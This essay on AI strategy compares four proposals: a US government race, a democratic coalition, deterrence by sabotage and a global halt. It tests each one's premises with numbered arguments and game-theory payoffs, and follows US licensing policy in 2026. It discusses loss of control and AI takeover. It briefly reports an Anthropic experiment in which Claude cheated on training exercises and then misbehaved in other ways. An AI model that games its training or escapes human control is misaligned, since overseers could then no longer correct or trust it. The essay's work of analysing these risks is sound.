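# What Four AI Strategies Assume: National Project, Democratic Entente, Sabotage Deterrence and Global Halt

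## How a forecast about AI becomes a strategy

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Several companies are openly trying to build it, and since 2024 technologists and researchers have published advice to governments on what to do if those companies succeed soon. Four of these strategies start from much the same forecast, but no government could follow all four at once.

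Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), most directly in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, that the United States must beat China to superintelligence, and called for a government-led project to do so. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued since *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), and again in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), that a coalition, or entente, of democracies should take and keep a lead in powerful AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the nonprofit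 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt.

The writers who give dates give similar ones. Aschenbrenner thought AI could match people at knowledge work as soon as 2027. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei saw a decent chance of "powerful AI" within one to two years and a very strong chance within the next few. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for automating AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Such small differences can hardly explain why one writer wants to build the technology first and another wants to forbid it, so the disagreement must come from what each writer adds to the forecast.

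### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI about as capable as people across nearly all intellectual work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses the benchmark of an AI that could replace any remote employee. Superintelligence is well beyond that, but writers define it differently. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with people task by task, while Barnett and Scher compare it with humanity as a whole in every strategically important activity. Amodei avoids both terms and writes of "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and would run as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Two forecasts of "within three years" may therefore refer to different systems.

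A timeline is an estimate of how long until AI reaches a stated level of ability. Takeoff is the climb from AGI to superintelligence, and its speed is a separate question from its date. Those who expect a fast takeoff usually expect an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research on their own and each generation builds the next. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a single AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, and an owner who makes 10,000 copies of it. Even if all that labor sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

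Alignment is the work of making AI reliably do what its developers intend. It is hard because a model's behavior comes from an automated training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs look right. Scher and colleagues point out that no one can then set the model's goals by hand. If alignment fails in a system that is capable enough, the result could be loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they built. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats this as the least familiar of three dangers in an arms race, and one that could leave the AI itself at the top of the international order.

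### One forecast, two policies

Take the bare claim that superintelligence may arrive within a few years. No policy follows from it. A recommendation also depends on what would happen under each course of action, and on which result would be worse. Someone who expected superintelligence to be easy to control and of little use in war could accept the forecast and carry on as before. An auxiliary premise is a claim that must join a timeline before any policy follows. Here is one set of them:

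1. Superintelligence may arrive within a few years.
2. The first state to control it will gain a decisive advantage, meaning superiority so great that no rival can effectively resist.
3. A hostile rival will keep building it, whatever one's own side does.
4. One's own side can finish first.
5. With reasonable care, developers can keep it under control.
6. Defeat by the rival would be worse than whatever risk of losing control remains.
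7. Therefore one's own side should race.

And here is another:

1. Superintelligence may arrive within a few years.
2. Nobody knows how to align it, and nobody will learn in so short a time.
3. Whoever builds it will therefore probably lose control of it.
4. Loss of control would be far worse than forgoing an advantage over a rival.
5. States can agree to stop, check on one another and deal with anyone who cheats.
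6. Therefore states should halt until they can show that superintelligence is safe.

Line 1 is identical in both arguments. Both are simplifications, and few of the writers above would accept either as it stands, but they are useful for testing how a change in one assumption affects the conclusion. If the racing argument adopts the pessimism about alignment and nothing else changes, winning means being the first to lose control, so there is no longer a case for racing. There is still no case for a treaty, because the rival in line 3 is still building. There is, however, a reason to stop the rival by some means other than agreement, which is close to the thinking behind deterrence by sabotage. If instead alignment stays manageable and the rival becomes willing to stop, a halt is possible, but a government that trusts its engineers and wants the decisive advantage may see no reason to accept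 one.

### The premises that recur

The value of a lead depends largely on the speed of takeoff. A lead is the time by which one country's or coalition's AI is ahead of its nearest rival's. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues guessed that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Being six months behind is tolerable in most industries, but if AI improving itself packed a decade of progress into a year, six months would amount to five years of progress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also allows for a slow arrival, in which states and societies have time to adapt and coming second might be tolerable. Whoever holds a lead can also use part of it to proceed more cautiously and still finish first.

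Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of decisive advantage. In the weaker, a state can subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still work, so a nuclear-armed country could expect to survive as an independent power. It could not expect this under the stronger, a "strategic monopoly", in which the leading state has also overturned the nuclear balance. An argument that superintelligence decides everything depends on a strategic monopoly.

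Opinions on how hard alignment will be range from worried to despairing. Amodei calls misalignment a real risk but denies that it is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's co-founder and president, are at the despairing end. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they claim that people lose control of superhuman AI by default, and that this threatens human survival. If they are right, it makes no difference which country builds it.

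Reciprocity is the question of whether a rival would hold back if one's own side did, and whether anyone could check. These are separate conditions, since a government might want to stop but have no way to prove that it had, or might be open to inspection but have no intention of stopping. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt both, because militaries want exactly the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid and verification mechanisms are missing. Scher and colleagues think checking is practical, because frontier AI takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. But they concede that, as of mid-2025, neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. They hope leaders who came to understand the danger would change their minds, so this premise is partly a prediction that leaders can be persuaded.

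Then there is a premise about value: how bad is defeat by a rival, compared with loss of control? A little algebra helps. Let D be the badness of defeat, L the badness of losing control, and p the probability that racing ends in loss of control. In the simplest case, holding back means certain defeat, and racing means victory unless control fails. Racing is then the better bet as long as p × L is smaller than D, that is, as long as

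p < D / L.

Someone who thinks defeat is as bad as extinction will race unless racing is certain to cause extinction, while someone who thinks extinction is a hundred times worse will stop once the risk reaches 1%. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that the same attitude could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who was asked what chance of igniting the atmosphere would be acceptable in the first atomic test and answered three in a million. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) compares the stakes in a game model, in which the cost of losing control may exceed the entire value of winning.

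The probability p is a matter of fact, though it is hard to estimate. The ratio D / L also depends partly on facts, such as how a victorious rival would behave, and Aschenbrenner admits in *Situational Awareness* that he does not know the Chinese leadership's intentions. But two people could agree on all these facts and still weigh subjugation against extinction differently. People who agree on the size of the risk can also disagree on policy. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They also report that Amodei, who runs a company that builds frontier AI, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization at 10–25%. His figure covers more than extinction, so the two are not strictly comparable. Even so, their main disagreement is probably not over p.

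### Two meanings of "offense"

Writers on AI strategy often say that AI favors offense, which can mean either of two things. One is about the offense-defense balance, or whether a technology helps attackers more than defenders. The attackers here are mostly terrorists and other rogue actors misusing AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an engineered virus would spread faster than anyone could develop a cure, and that operators of power grids and water systems leave known software flaws unpatched for years. Amodei also sees a strong advantage for attackers in biology. This premise matters for deciding who should have access to capable AI.

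The other meaning is sabotage vulnerability, or how easily a rival state could find and disable an AI project's datacenter. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground datacenter from hypersonic missiles, and that burying one would make construction take three to five times as long. Whether a threat of sabotage would deter anyone depends partly on this premise.

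Neither claim implies the other, and one may well become more true over time as the other becomes less so. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level of ability falls threefold each year, or 243-fold over five years. A project that needed 100,000 chips at the start would then need about 400 of the same chips, few enough to hide in an ordinary building. Saboteurs would have a much harder time finding it, while many more people could afford to build an equally capable AI and misuse it. So even if AI favors offense in the first sense, deterrence by sabotage may or may not last.

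### The removal test

A reader can find out which premises a strategy depends on by writing out its argument in numbered lines, quoting the stated premises and adding any missing ones, marked as implied. The reader can then remove a premise and check whether the conclusion still follows. If it doesn't, the argument needs that premise. Removing a premise only means no longer assuming it, which is weaker than assuming the opposite.

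A short argument by Trent Kannegieter makes a good trial, since it concerns timelines and belongs to none of the four camps. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, replied to Aschenbrenner that merely moving the date changes the right policy. Written out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. AGI is at least a decade away. (Implied. Kannegieter argues only that 2027 is too early, and treats a decade's delay as a supposition.)
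2. "A decade until AGI means a decade of progress on AI safety." (Stated.)
3. A hostile rival will not use the same decade to draw level. (Implied.)
4. Therefore governments have no need of desperate measures to win a race.

Line 2 is necessary because without it, ten years may pass with no progress in safety research, and governments would face the same choice later. Line 3 is also necessary, unless something else fills the gap, because without it a government may end the decade with better safety methods but no lead, having only postponed the desperate measures. Kannegieter mentions "geopolitical trust-building" as one thing the extra years could bring, and whether line 3 is needed depends largely on whether that trust could make up for the lack of a lead.

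Most of Kannegieter's article supports line 1 indirectly, by listing reasons to doubt Aschenbrenner's date, including the claim that language models cannot reason. Progress has since undercut those doubts. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that AI models produce most of the code at major AI companies. This weakens line 1 but does not affect whether the conclusion follows from lines 1, 2 and 3. Someone with a better reason to expect a long wait could revive the argument, but they would still need to defend lines 2 and 3, because a long timeline does not determine a policy by itself any more than a short one does.

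The test can miss premises that matter when two of them each support a conclusion on their own, because removing either one changes nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a state racing to superintelligence threatens its rivals if it loses control of the AI, and threatens them equally if it keeps control and the AI is powerful. The rivals would still have cause for alarm without the claim that alignment is hard, or without the claim about decisive advantage. The reason for sabotage disappears only when both claims are removed, so testing this kind of argument requires removing premises in pairs.

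## The case for a government-led race to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner calls his government-led national project The Project. He presents it largely as a forecast that the government will take charge whether anyone likes it or not. He also argues for supporting it, on the grounds that the United States has to win the race and that no private company is fit to control superintelligence.

### From trend lines to decisive advantage

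Aschenbrenner extrapolates his timeline from past progress. In his judgment, OpenAI's language models went from the abilities of a preschooler to those of a smart high-schooler between 2019 and 2023. Developers were using more computing power and finding more efficient algorithms, and each trend roughly tripled the effective computation behind a model every year. They also removed obstacles that kept models from using their abilities, such as a lack of tools. If all this continued, models would make another jump of the same size by 2027, and AI could then do an AI researcher's work.

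He expects an intelligence recursion to follow, which he calls an "intelligence explosion". Hundreds of millions of copies of such an AI would make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. On his schedule, the explosion is under way by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence exists by 2030.

Superintelligence would then speed up weapons research too. Aschenbrenner expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, and his main evidence for what that would mean is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if the intelligence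 explosion is fast.

The Gulf War comparison supports a weaker claim. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had spent years building its better equipment and training with it. A state that leads in research still has to manufacture what its AI designs. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would run the factories, and that superhuman hacking might cripple an enemy's forces without any factories. He suggests that a nuclear arsenal could also be defeated, with better sensors to find submarines, tiny drones to sabotage missiles before launch and interceptors to stop the rest. He cites Iran's attack on Israel, in which defenders stopped 99% of 300 missiles. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, three would have got through. No government would attack a nuclear power while relying on a defense like that, so his claim depends on much better defenses, or on inventions that nobody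 can yet describe. The claim may still be true, but it is conjecture, and he is too confident when he writes, "It would simply be no contest."

He rated China's chances higher than many Americans did in 2024. Its chips gave two to three times less performance for the money, but he thought China could afford the extra expense. In a decade it had added roughly as much generating capacity as the whole United States has. It could also steal American algorithms, because the labs protected them so badly. He was less sure that China's leaders would make the effort, but advised planning as though they would. He feared them because of the Communist Party's record, including mass surveillance and the detention of a million Uyghurs. He also feared that superintelligence could let any dictatorship last forever, because robotic soldiers and police that always obey would remove the risk of a coup or a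 revolt.

The remaining problem is alignment. In 2024 developers steered AI mainly by training it towards answers that people rated highly. Aschenbrenner expects this to fail once the raters can't tell good work from bad, as when an AI writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented. In his plan, researchers would begin by aligning systems only somewhat smarter than people. They would use AI assistants to find suspicious lines of code and other tools to check a model's inner workings for signs of lying. They would also study whether a model that learns honesty on easy problems stays honest on hard ones. They would then hand alignment research over to the aligned systems, which would work out how to align their successors. In case the plan failed, the project would keep its AI on isolated computers under constant monitoring. Aschenbrenner sees "a pretty reasonable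 shot" of aligning the early systems, but he is scared of what comes after them and admits that people are "counting way too much on luck".

### What the lead is for

A lead would give the United States time for safety work, and supporters of a democratic entente want a lead partly for the same reason. It would also let the United States impose rules on everyone else, and Aschenbrenner thinks there is no other way to get such rules. He points out that when the superpowers reduced their arsenals in the 1980s, they kept thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. But a state that secretly broke a ban on superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage. He calls this "breakout" and thinks the temptation, and the fear that others would give in to it, would wreck any treaty.

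The United States would therefore bargain with China late, once China could see that it was going to lose. It would offer to stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would accept safety rules and a ban on proliferation. Other countries, democratic or not, would get a similar offer, which he likens to Atoms for Peace, the American program that shared civilian nuclear technology. The United States would promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them, and they would give up any projects of their own. Close allies would be partners from the start. His precedent is the Quebec Agreement, a secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea would contribute their place in the chip supply chain.

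Aschenbrenner imagines the government working with AI labs much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so the Project need not involve outright nationalization. The leading labs would "voluntarily" merge, enter a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies, and move a few hundred researchers to a secure site. Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials. Companies could sell civilian applications after the most dangerous period had passed. He wants the government in charge because he doubts that any company could keep out Chinese spies, and because a chief executive who controlled superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government.

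Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal. Its top recommendation for 2024 was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as the critics Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman noted in AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. The Commission was recommending what Aschenbrenner said he was mainly predicting, and its goal was AGI, whereas his argument is about superintelligence. If the Commission meant AGI in the usual sense, its case for a race is weaker. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state might benefit from AGI by spreading it through the economy, in which case it would matter less who had developed it first.

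### Stated and unstated premises

Written out for the removal test, the argument looks like this:

1. AI will be able to do an AI researcher's work by about 2027. (Stated and argued.)
2. Automated research will soon afterwards produce superintelligence. (Stated and argued.)
3. Superintelligence will give its first owner a decisive advantage, even over nuclear powers. (Stated, and argued from analogy and conjecture.)
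4. China is able to compete, and will. (Stated. He argues for the ability and advises assuming the will.)
5. A Chinese victory could end freedom everywhere. (Stated, and argued from the Party's record.)
6. No treaty will hold until one side has clearly won. (Stated and briefly argued.)
7. Alignment is unsolved, but a project with a good lead can solve it in time. (Stated. He argues that it is solvable and hopes that there will be time.)
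8. Only the government can keep the work secure and control it responsibly. (Stated and argued.)
9. Rivals will not stop the project by theft, sabotage or attack. (Implied.)
10. The people in charge of the winning project will not abuse their power. (Implied, apart from an expression of hope.)
11. Defeat by China would be worse than the remaining risk of losing control. (Implied.)
12. Therefore the US government should lead a race to superintelligence.

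No other premise supports as much of Aschenbrenner's argument as line 3, the claim that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, so the thin evidence for it is a serious problem. He concedes that the United States could fall behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles and make up for it elsewhere. If superintelligence gave no decisive advantage, a Chinese lead in it would likewise be a setback that America could recover from. Lines 6 and 8 would also weaken, because he rejects treaties on the ground that a cheater would gain so much, and distrusts companies on the ground that their AI could overpower the state.

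Line 7 claims both that researchers can solve alignment and that they can do it during an intelligence explosion that lasts about a year. The second claim could be false even if the first is true. Aschenbrenner is very confident that researchers could solve alignment eventually, but the race requires them to solve it in time. If they can't, the United States is rushing to build an AI that it will not control, and its lead is useful only if it stops. Aschenbrenner also acknowledges that his plan is circular, because researchers would have to trust the AI systems that do the alignment research before they had a reliable way to tell which systems deserve trust.

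He offers little support for line 9, although he knows it is in doubt. He wants far better security and protection for the datacenters, and he expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous". If line 9 is false, the project might never finish, or a rival might use stolen copies to finish at the same time. His remedy is the deal America would offer once its victory was certain. But China would have the most reason to strike at that point, and nobody could enforce a promise of non-interference from a state about to become unstoppable.

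### Whether the race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman build an argument on this weakness. They grant that superintelligence would bring decisive advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that anyone who supports a race must make similar assumptions, and that these assumptions are reason to expect the race to be disastrous.

Their first reason is the risk of war. A technology that cancels nuclear deterrence threatens the survival of every nuclear power that lacks it. China would have a motive to attack American datacenters and chip factories before the project finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of such an attack. China might not have noticed what superintelligence means, but then there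 would be nobody to race against. The project might stay secret, but its buildings and energy use would be hard to hide, and spies infiltrated even the original Manhattan Project. Or China might think it could win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Better protection against spies does not solve the problem, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the work has more reason to attack.

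Even if the project survived long enough to succeed, an AI able to defeat any army could also defeat its owner's, so losing control of it would be as bad as losing to China. Katzke and Futerman argue that decisive advantage also makes loss of control more likely. Rivals could match slow improvement, so a decisive advantage would require very fast improvement, which would give engineers the least time to develop new methods of control.

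Even an obedient superintelligence would be dangerous at home, because the few people who commanded it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Aschenbrenner replies that the American military could already seize power if it wanted to, but that institutions hundreds of years old prevent it. He lists generals who refuse illegal orders among these safeguards. Yet in his own account of dictatorship, a robotic army is dangerous because it never refuses. The Project would give an American president the means to build one, and Aschenbrenner offers little more than a hope that constitutional traditions would then restrain the president. This is probably the most damaging objection to his argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, since it requires no assumptions about China.

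If racing is so dangerous, Katzke and Futerman reason, each side should prefer that nobody race. They call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with numbers. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Now let q be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back oneself is then worth 10q, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), which comes to 1 + q. Holding back is the better choice when

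10q > 1 + q, or q > 1/9.

So a government would need to be only about 11% sure of its rival. The paper also concludes that the worse the race is, the less reliable inspections have to be, but it doesn't calculate this figure for its table.

The result depends on the payoff from racing alone. If it were 12 instead of 2, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and Aschenbrenner's fear of breakout would be justified. Katzke and Futerman keep the payoff low by assuming defensive realism, the theory that states seek security rather than domination. Such a state gains little by overtaking a rival that has stopped. They defend the assumption by saying that advocates of a race want only to protect the United States. But advocates see China's motives differently, and Aschenbrenner describes a Chinese government that wants a world order centered on itself. If he is right, China would place a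 high value on winning alone and would cheat unless it expected to get caught. This is the best reply to *The Manhattan Trap*, though it makes the case for racing depend on Chinese intentions, which Aschenbrenner says he does not know.

Another reply rests on confidence in alignment, and Katzke and Futerman give an example of it themselves. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. If the government considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, it will go ahead. Inspections would have to bring that 20% below 10% before restraint made sense, a much stricter requirement than in the trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but a government's choice may well depend on it.

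The danger of war is harder for supporters of a race to dismiss. They can argue that fear of nuclear retaliation would deter China from attacking American soil. Katzke and Futerman reply that China might still risk a limited attack, and cite a war game in which countries that had fallen behind regularly turned to force. War games are weak evidence, since the players risk nothing. But Aschenbrenner also expects pressure to strike first, so he cannot consistently call the danger far-fetched.

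### How much the winner would gain

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with a table of payoffs that a supporter of racing might accept. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. The paper then argues that a race is more dangerous than its supporters admit, and lowers the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1.

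That change alone does not remove the incentive to race. A country still gets 4 instead of 3 by racing against a rival that holds back, and 1 instead of 0 by racing against one that races. To argue that racing is against a country's own interest, a critic has to show either that victory is worth less than it seems or that the country's decision to race affects what its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue for both.

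Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the dangers that remain after one side wins the race. Alignment research might prevent a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but people could still misuse an obedient AI, and a loser could still start a war to avoid subjugation. Companies and governments could also hand over one decision after another to AI, each for good competitive reasons, until people were no longer in charge. Countries need laws and agreements to deal with these problems, and those take time to negotiate. Supporters of fast development point out that alignment researchers learn more from more capable models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the models at each level of ability. Alignment research also matters less if nobody is willing to stop when a test shows that the next model would be unsafe.

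They also doubt that finishing first would bring a decisive advantage. If AI progresses through numbered levels, level 30 might dominate level 15 but have no great advantage over level 29, so the winner would need a large lead. Keeping that lead is difficult when a rival can steal a finished model or train its own on the leader's outputs. They rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-point scale, where five means being able to resist the best-equipped foreign spies. Military strength may also depend on having factories that can build large numbers of weapons such as drones. They cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who concluded from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to quickly bring military dominance.

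Each of these doubts has an answer. If an intelligence explosion occurs, a rival a few months behind might be many levels behind, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is an open question. History is a poor guide here because no earlier technology did research on its own successor. Theft is one of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting a government project, so it is a stronger objection to racing with today's security than to The Project as he designed it. Manufacturing seems the hardest problem, because an explosion in software would not by itself produce drones. His argument would have to rely on hacking, or on a lead long enough for robot factories to multiply.

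If victory were worth less than 3 in their table, a state would do better to hold back whenever its rival did, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma. It would then matter a great deal how likely the rival was to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are not sure what a country should do if its opponent is certain to race, but they think this is rarely certain and that an American race makes a Chinese one more likely. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that Aschenbrenner's supposedly descriptive forecast helps bring about the dangerous world it describes. He would probably answer that enormous AI revenues and yearly leaps in ability will alert China anyway. That seems right, but China's response could still depend on whether the United States appears to be seeking dominance.

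### American policy since 2024

Officials have repeated the aim of winning without adopting Aschenbrenner's means. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", and President Trump declared in a speech quoted in *Please Don't Win the AI Race* that America will win. But according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy*, his administration originally promised to keep the government out of the AI industry's way, which is nearly the opposite of a national project. Aschenbrenner's site, *Situational Awareness*, presents the 2024 version of the argument, which holds that alignment is unsolved but solvable and that the free world's survival is at stake.

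He had predicted that the mood in Washington would change around 2026 or 2027, after a frightening demonstration such as an AI that could hack critical systems. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities. On June 2 the president signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directed national security agencies to create a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and a framework for developers to volunteer unreleased models for assessment. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

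The government was soon acting as though it had a licensing system, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and a related Anthropic model, Fable, and the public lost access to both. Two weeks later OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given it "the green light" for a broad launch. A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases, but CNBC's report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also cites two people who said the government was choosing which companies could use the newest models. Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the arrangement a "de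 facto AI model licensing system". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June.

Aschenbrenner was right that the government would step in, and close to right about when and why. However, the government took control of who may use a finished model, while rival companies kept building the models. In 2024 he had listed licensing frontier AI among the plans that made a "category error", because he thought ordinary regulation would be far too slow for an intelligence explosion. The labs could still merge under government direction in 2027 or 2028, so his forecast has not failed. But officials who can already hold back a dangerous model may see less need for a Manhattan Project.

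These controls also don't obviously help the United States win. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that they could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their own models abroad. A company barred from selling a model can keep training it, but it loses revenue that would have paid for the next one. According to the Japanese trade site クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), the review also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download. A government trying mainly to keep powerful AI from China would be unlikely to make that exception.

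The events of 2026 also bear on lines 8 and 10. Aschenbrenner wanted the government in charge partly because courts, Congress and established procedures would limit what it could do. The Center for American Progress objects that the administration acted in near-total secrecy and without clear authority from Congress, while fighting Anthropic in court over a separate attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". Its article gives the hypothetical example of a president who lets only his own party have early access to a new model before an election, but it also accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate. Congress may yet add safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes a bill that would require independent audits and security testing. In October, however, the framework was still unpublished, and Conner could not tell which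 models it covered or whether it allowed companies to share them with foreign governments. Aschenbrenner's coalition would require such sharing, but Brennan Center (2026) reported that the June controls had barred foreigners from using Fable, and it mentioned no exception for allies.

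## The case for a coalition of democracies that keeps the lead

Amodei shares Aschenbrenner's fear of a Chinese victory, but he does not want a single government project. Competing companies would go on building AI under common laws, while an alliance of democracies kept advanced chips away from autocracies. The alliance would then give up part of its lead to build more carefully. Whether this works depends on how long the lead is and how much time the extra care takes.

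### What the coalition would offer and withhold

*Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about the good that powerful AI could do, and Amodei proposed the entente in a short passage on protecting democracy. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, expand its AI industry quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. Once it had a clear advantage, even a temporary one, it would use AI to gain military superiority. It would also offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accepted this offer, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they too would be better off accepting it than competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War.

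Amodei detailed the coalition's terms in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips freely, defend one another against hostile AI and adopt compatible safety rules, so that a company could satisfy several governments at once. They might also coordinate their approval of new medicines. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs but would have to reject AI-powered repression. Democracies would join first, followed by other countries willing to meet the standards. Amodei thinks the coalition is urgent because a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

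China's government is the one the coalition most needs to persuade, but it has the least reason to accept. Its leaders would have to give up tools of political control and trust an alliance that had armed itself against them. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) adds that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act, and that Beijing might move against Taiwan or the American AI industry while it still could. Amodei thinks the coalition could still contain the countries that stayed outside, so his plan could go ahead even if China refused. But the coalition would then be containing a nuclear power, and the benefits it offers would do little to make that safer.

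### Why democracies should keep building

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei gave the lead a second purpose. Besides protecting democracies from conquest, it would give them time to make AI safe.

He bases his timeline on scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and training. He also thinks that one generation of AI may be building the next without human help within one to two years. Anthropic had already written in its statement on the February 2025 Paris AI summit that powerful AI might arrive by 2026 or 2027 and would almost certainly arrive by 2030.

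Amodei next claims that misalignment is a real risk but not the probable default. The standard argument for the opposite view is that developers train a model on a huge variety of tasks, power helps with nearly all of them, and so the model will learn to seek power in general. Amodei replies that this assumes a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's research suggests to him that models pick up many humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among them.

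Amodei does accept a milder worry. Training is so complicated that models will sometimes turn out strange, and some of the strangeness may be persistent and destructive. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers told the company's model, Claude, not to cheat on training exercises where cheating was possible. It cheated, apparently concluded that it was a "bad person", and began to misbehave in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by inviting Claude to cheat, so that cheating no longer implied it was bad. The example supports both halves of Amodei's position, since the fault was easy to correct but few people would have predicted it.

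He then argues that democracies can't escape the risk by stopping. AI is too valuable, economically and militarily, for autocracies to give up, and he sees no way to enforce an agreement. If democracies stopped, he says, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". The most he could see in January was a "slight moderation" of the pace. Under his plan, democracies would deny autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment, which would delay them by a few years. Democracies could use this time to build powerful AI more carefully and still win comfortably.

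Amodei thinks defeat would be terrible because AI could make a dictatorship both unbeatable abroad and permanent at home. He is less certain than Aschenbrenner about whether a nuclear arsenal could stop such a dictatorship abroad. AI might hunt submarines, as Aschenbrenner imagined, but it might also manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons or hack the satellites that watch for launches. An aggressor might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda alone, without ever giving it a clear moment to threaten a nuclear response. Amodei admits that all of this may be infeasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to count on that.

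His argument, in numbered lines, is roughly this:

1. Powerful AI may arrive within one to two years, and very probably will within a few. (Stated and argued.)
2. A state that has it could dominate states that do not, perhaps even nuclear powers. (Stated, and argued as a possibility.)
3. An autocracy with that power could be permanent and perhaps global. (Stated and argued.)
4. Autocracies will not stop if democracies do. (Stated and briefly argued.)
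5. Misalignment is a real risk, but careful developers can probably avoid it. (Stated and argued.)
6. Chip controls can hold autocracies back for a few years. (Stated and argued.)
7. The resulting lead is long enough to pay for the care that line 5 requires. (Implied.)
8. Companies will spend the lead on care and not on beating one another. (Stated as something that laws must bring about.)
9. Democracies will not turn powerful AI on their own citizens. (Stated as something that limits must bring about.)
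10. Therefore democracies should form a coalition, withhold chips from autocracies, and keep building carefully.

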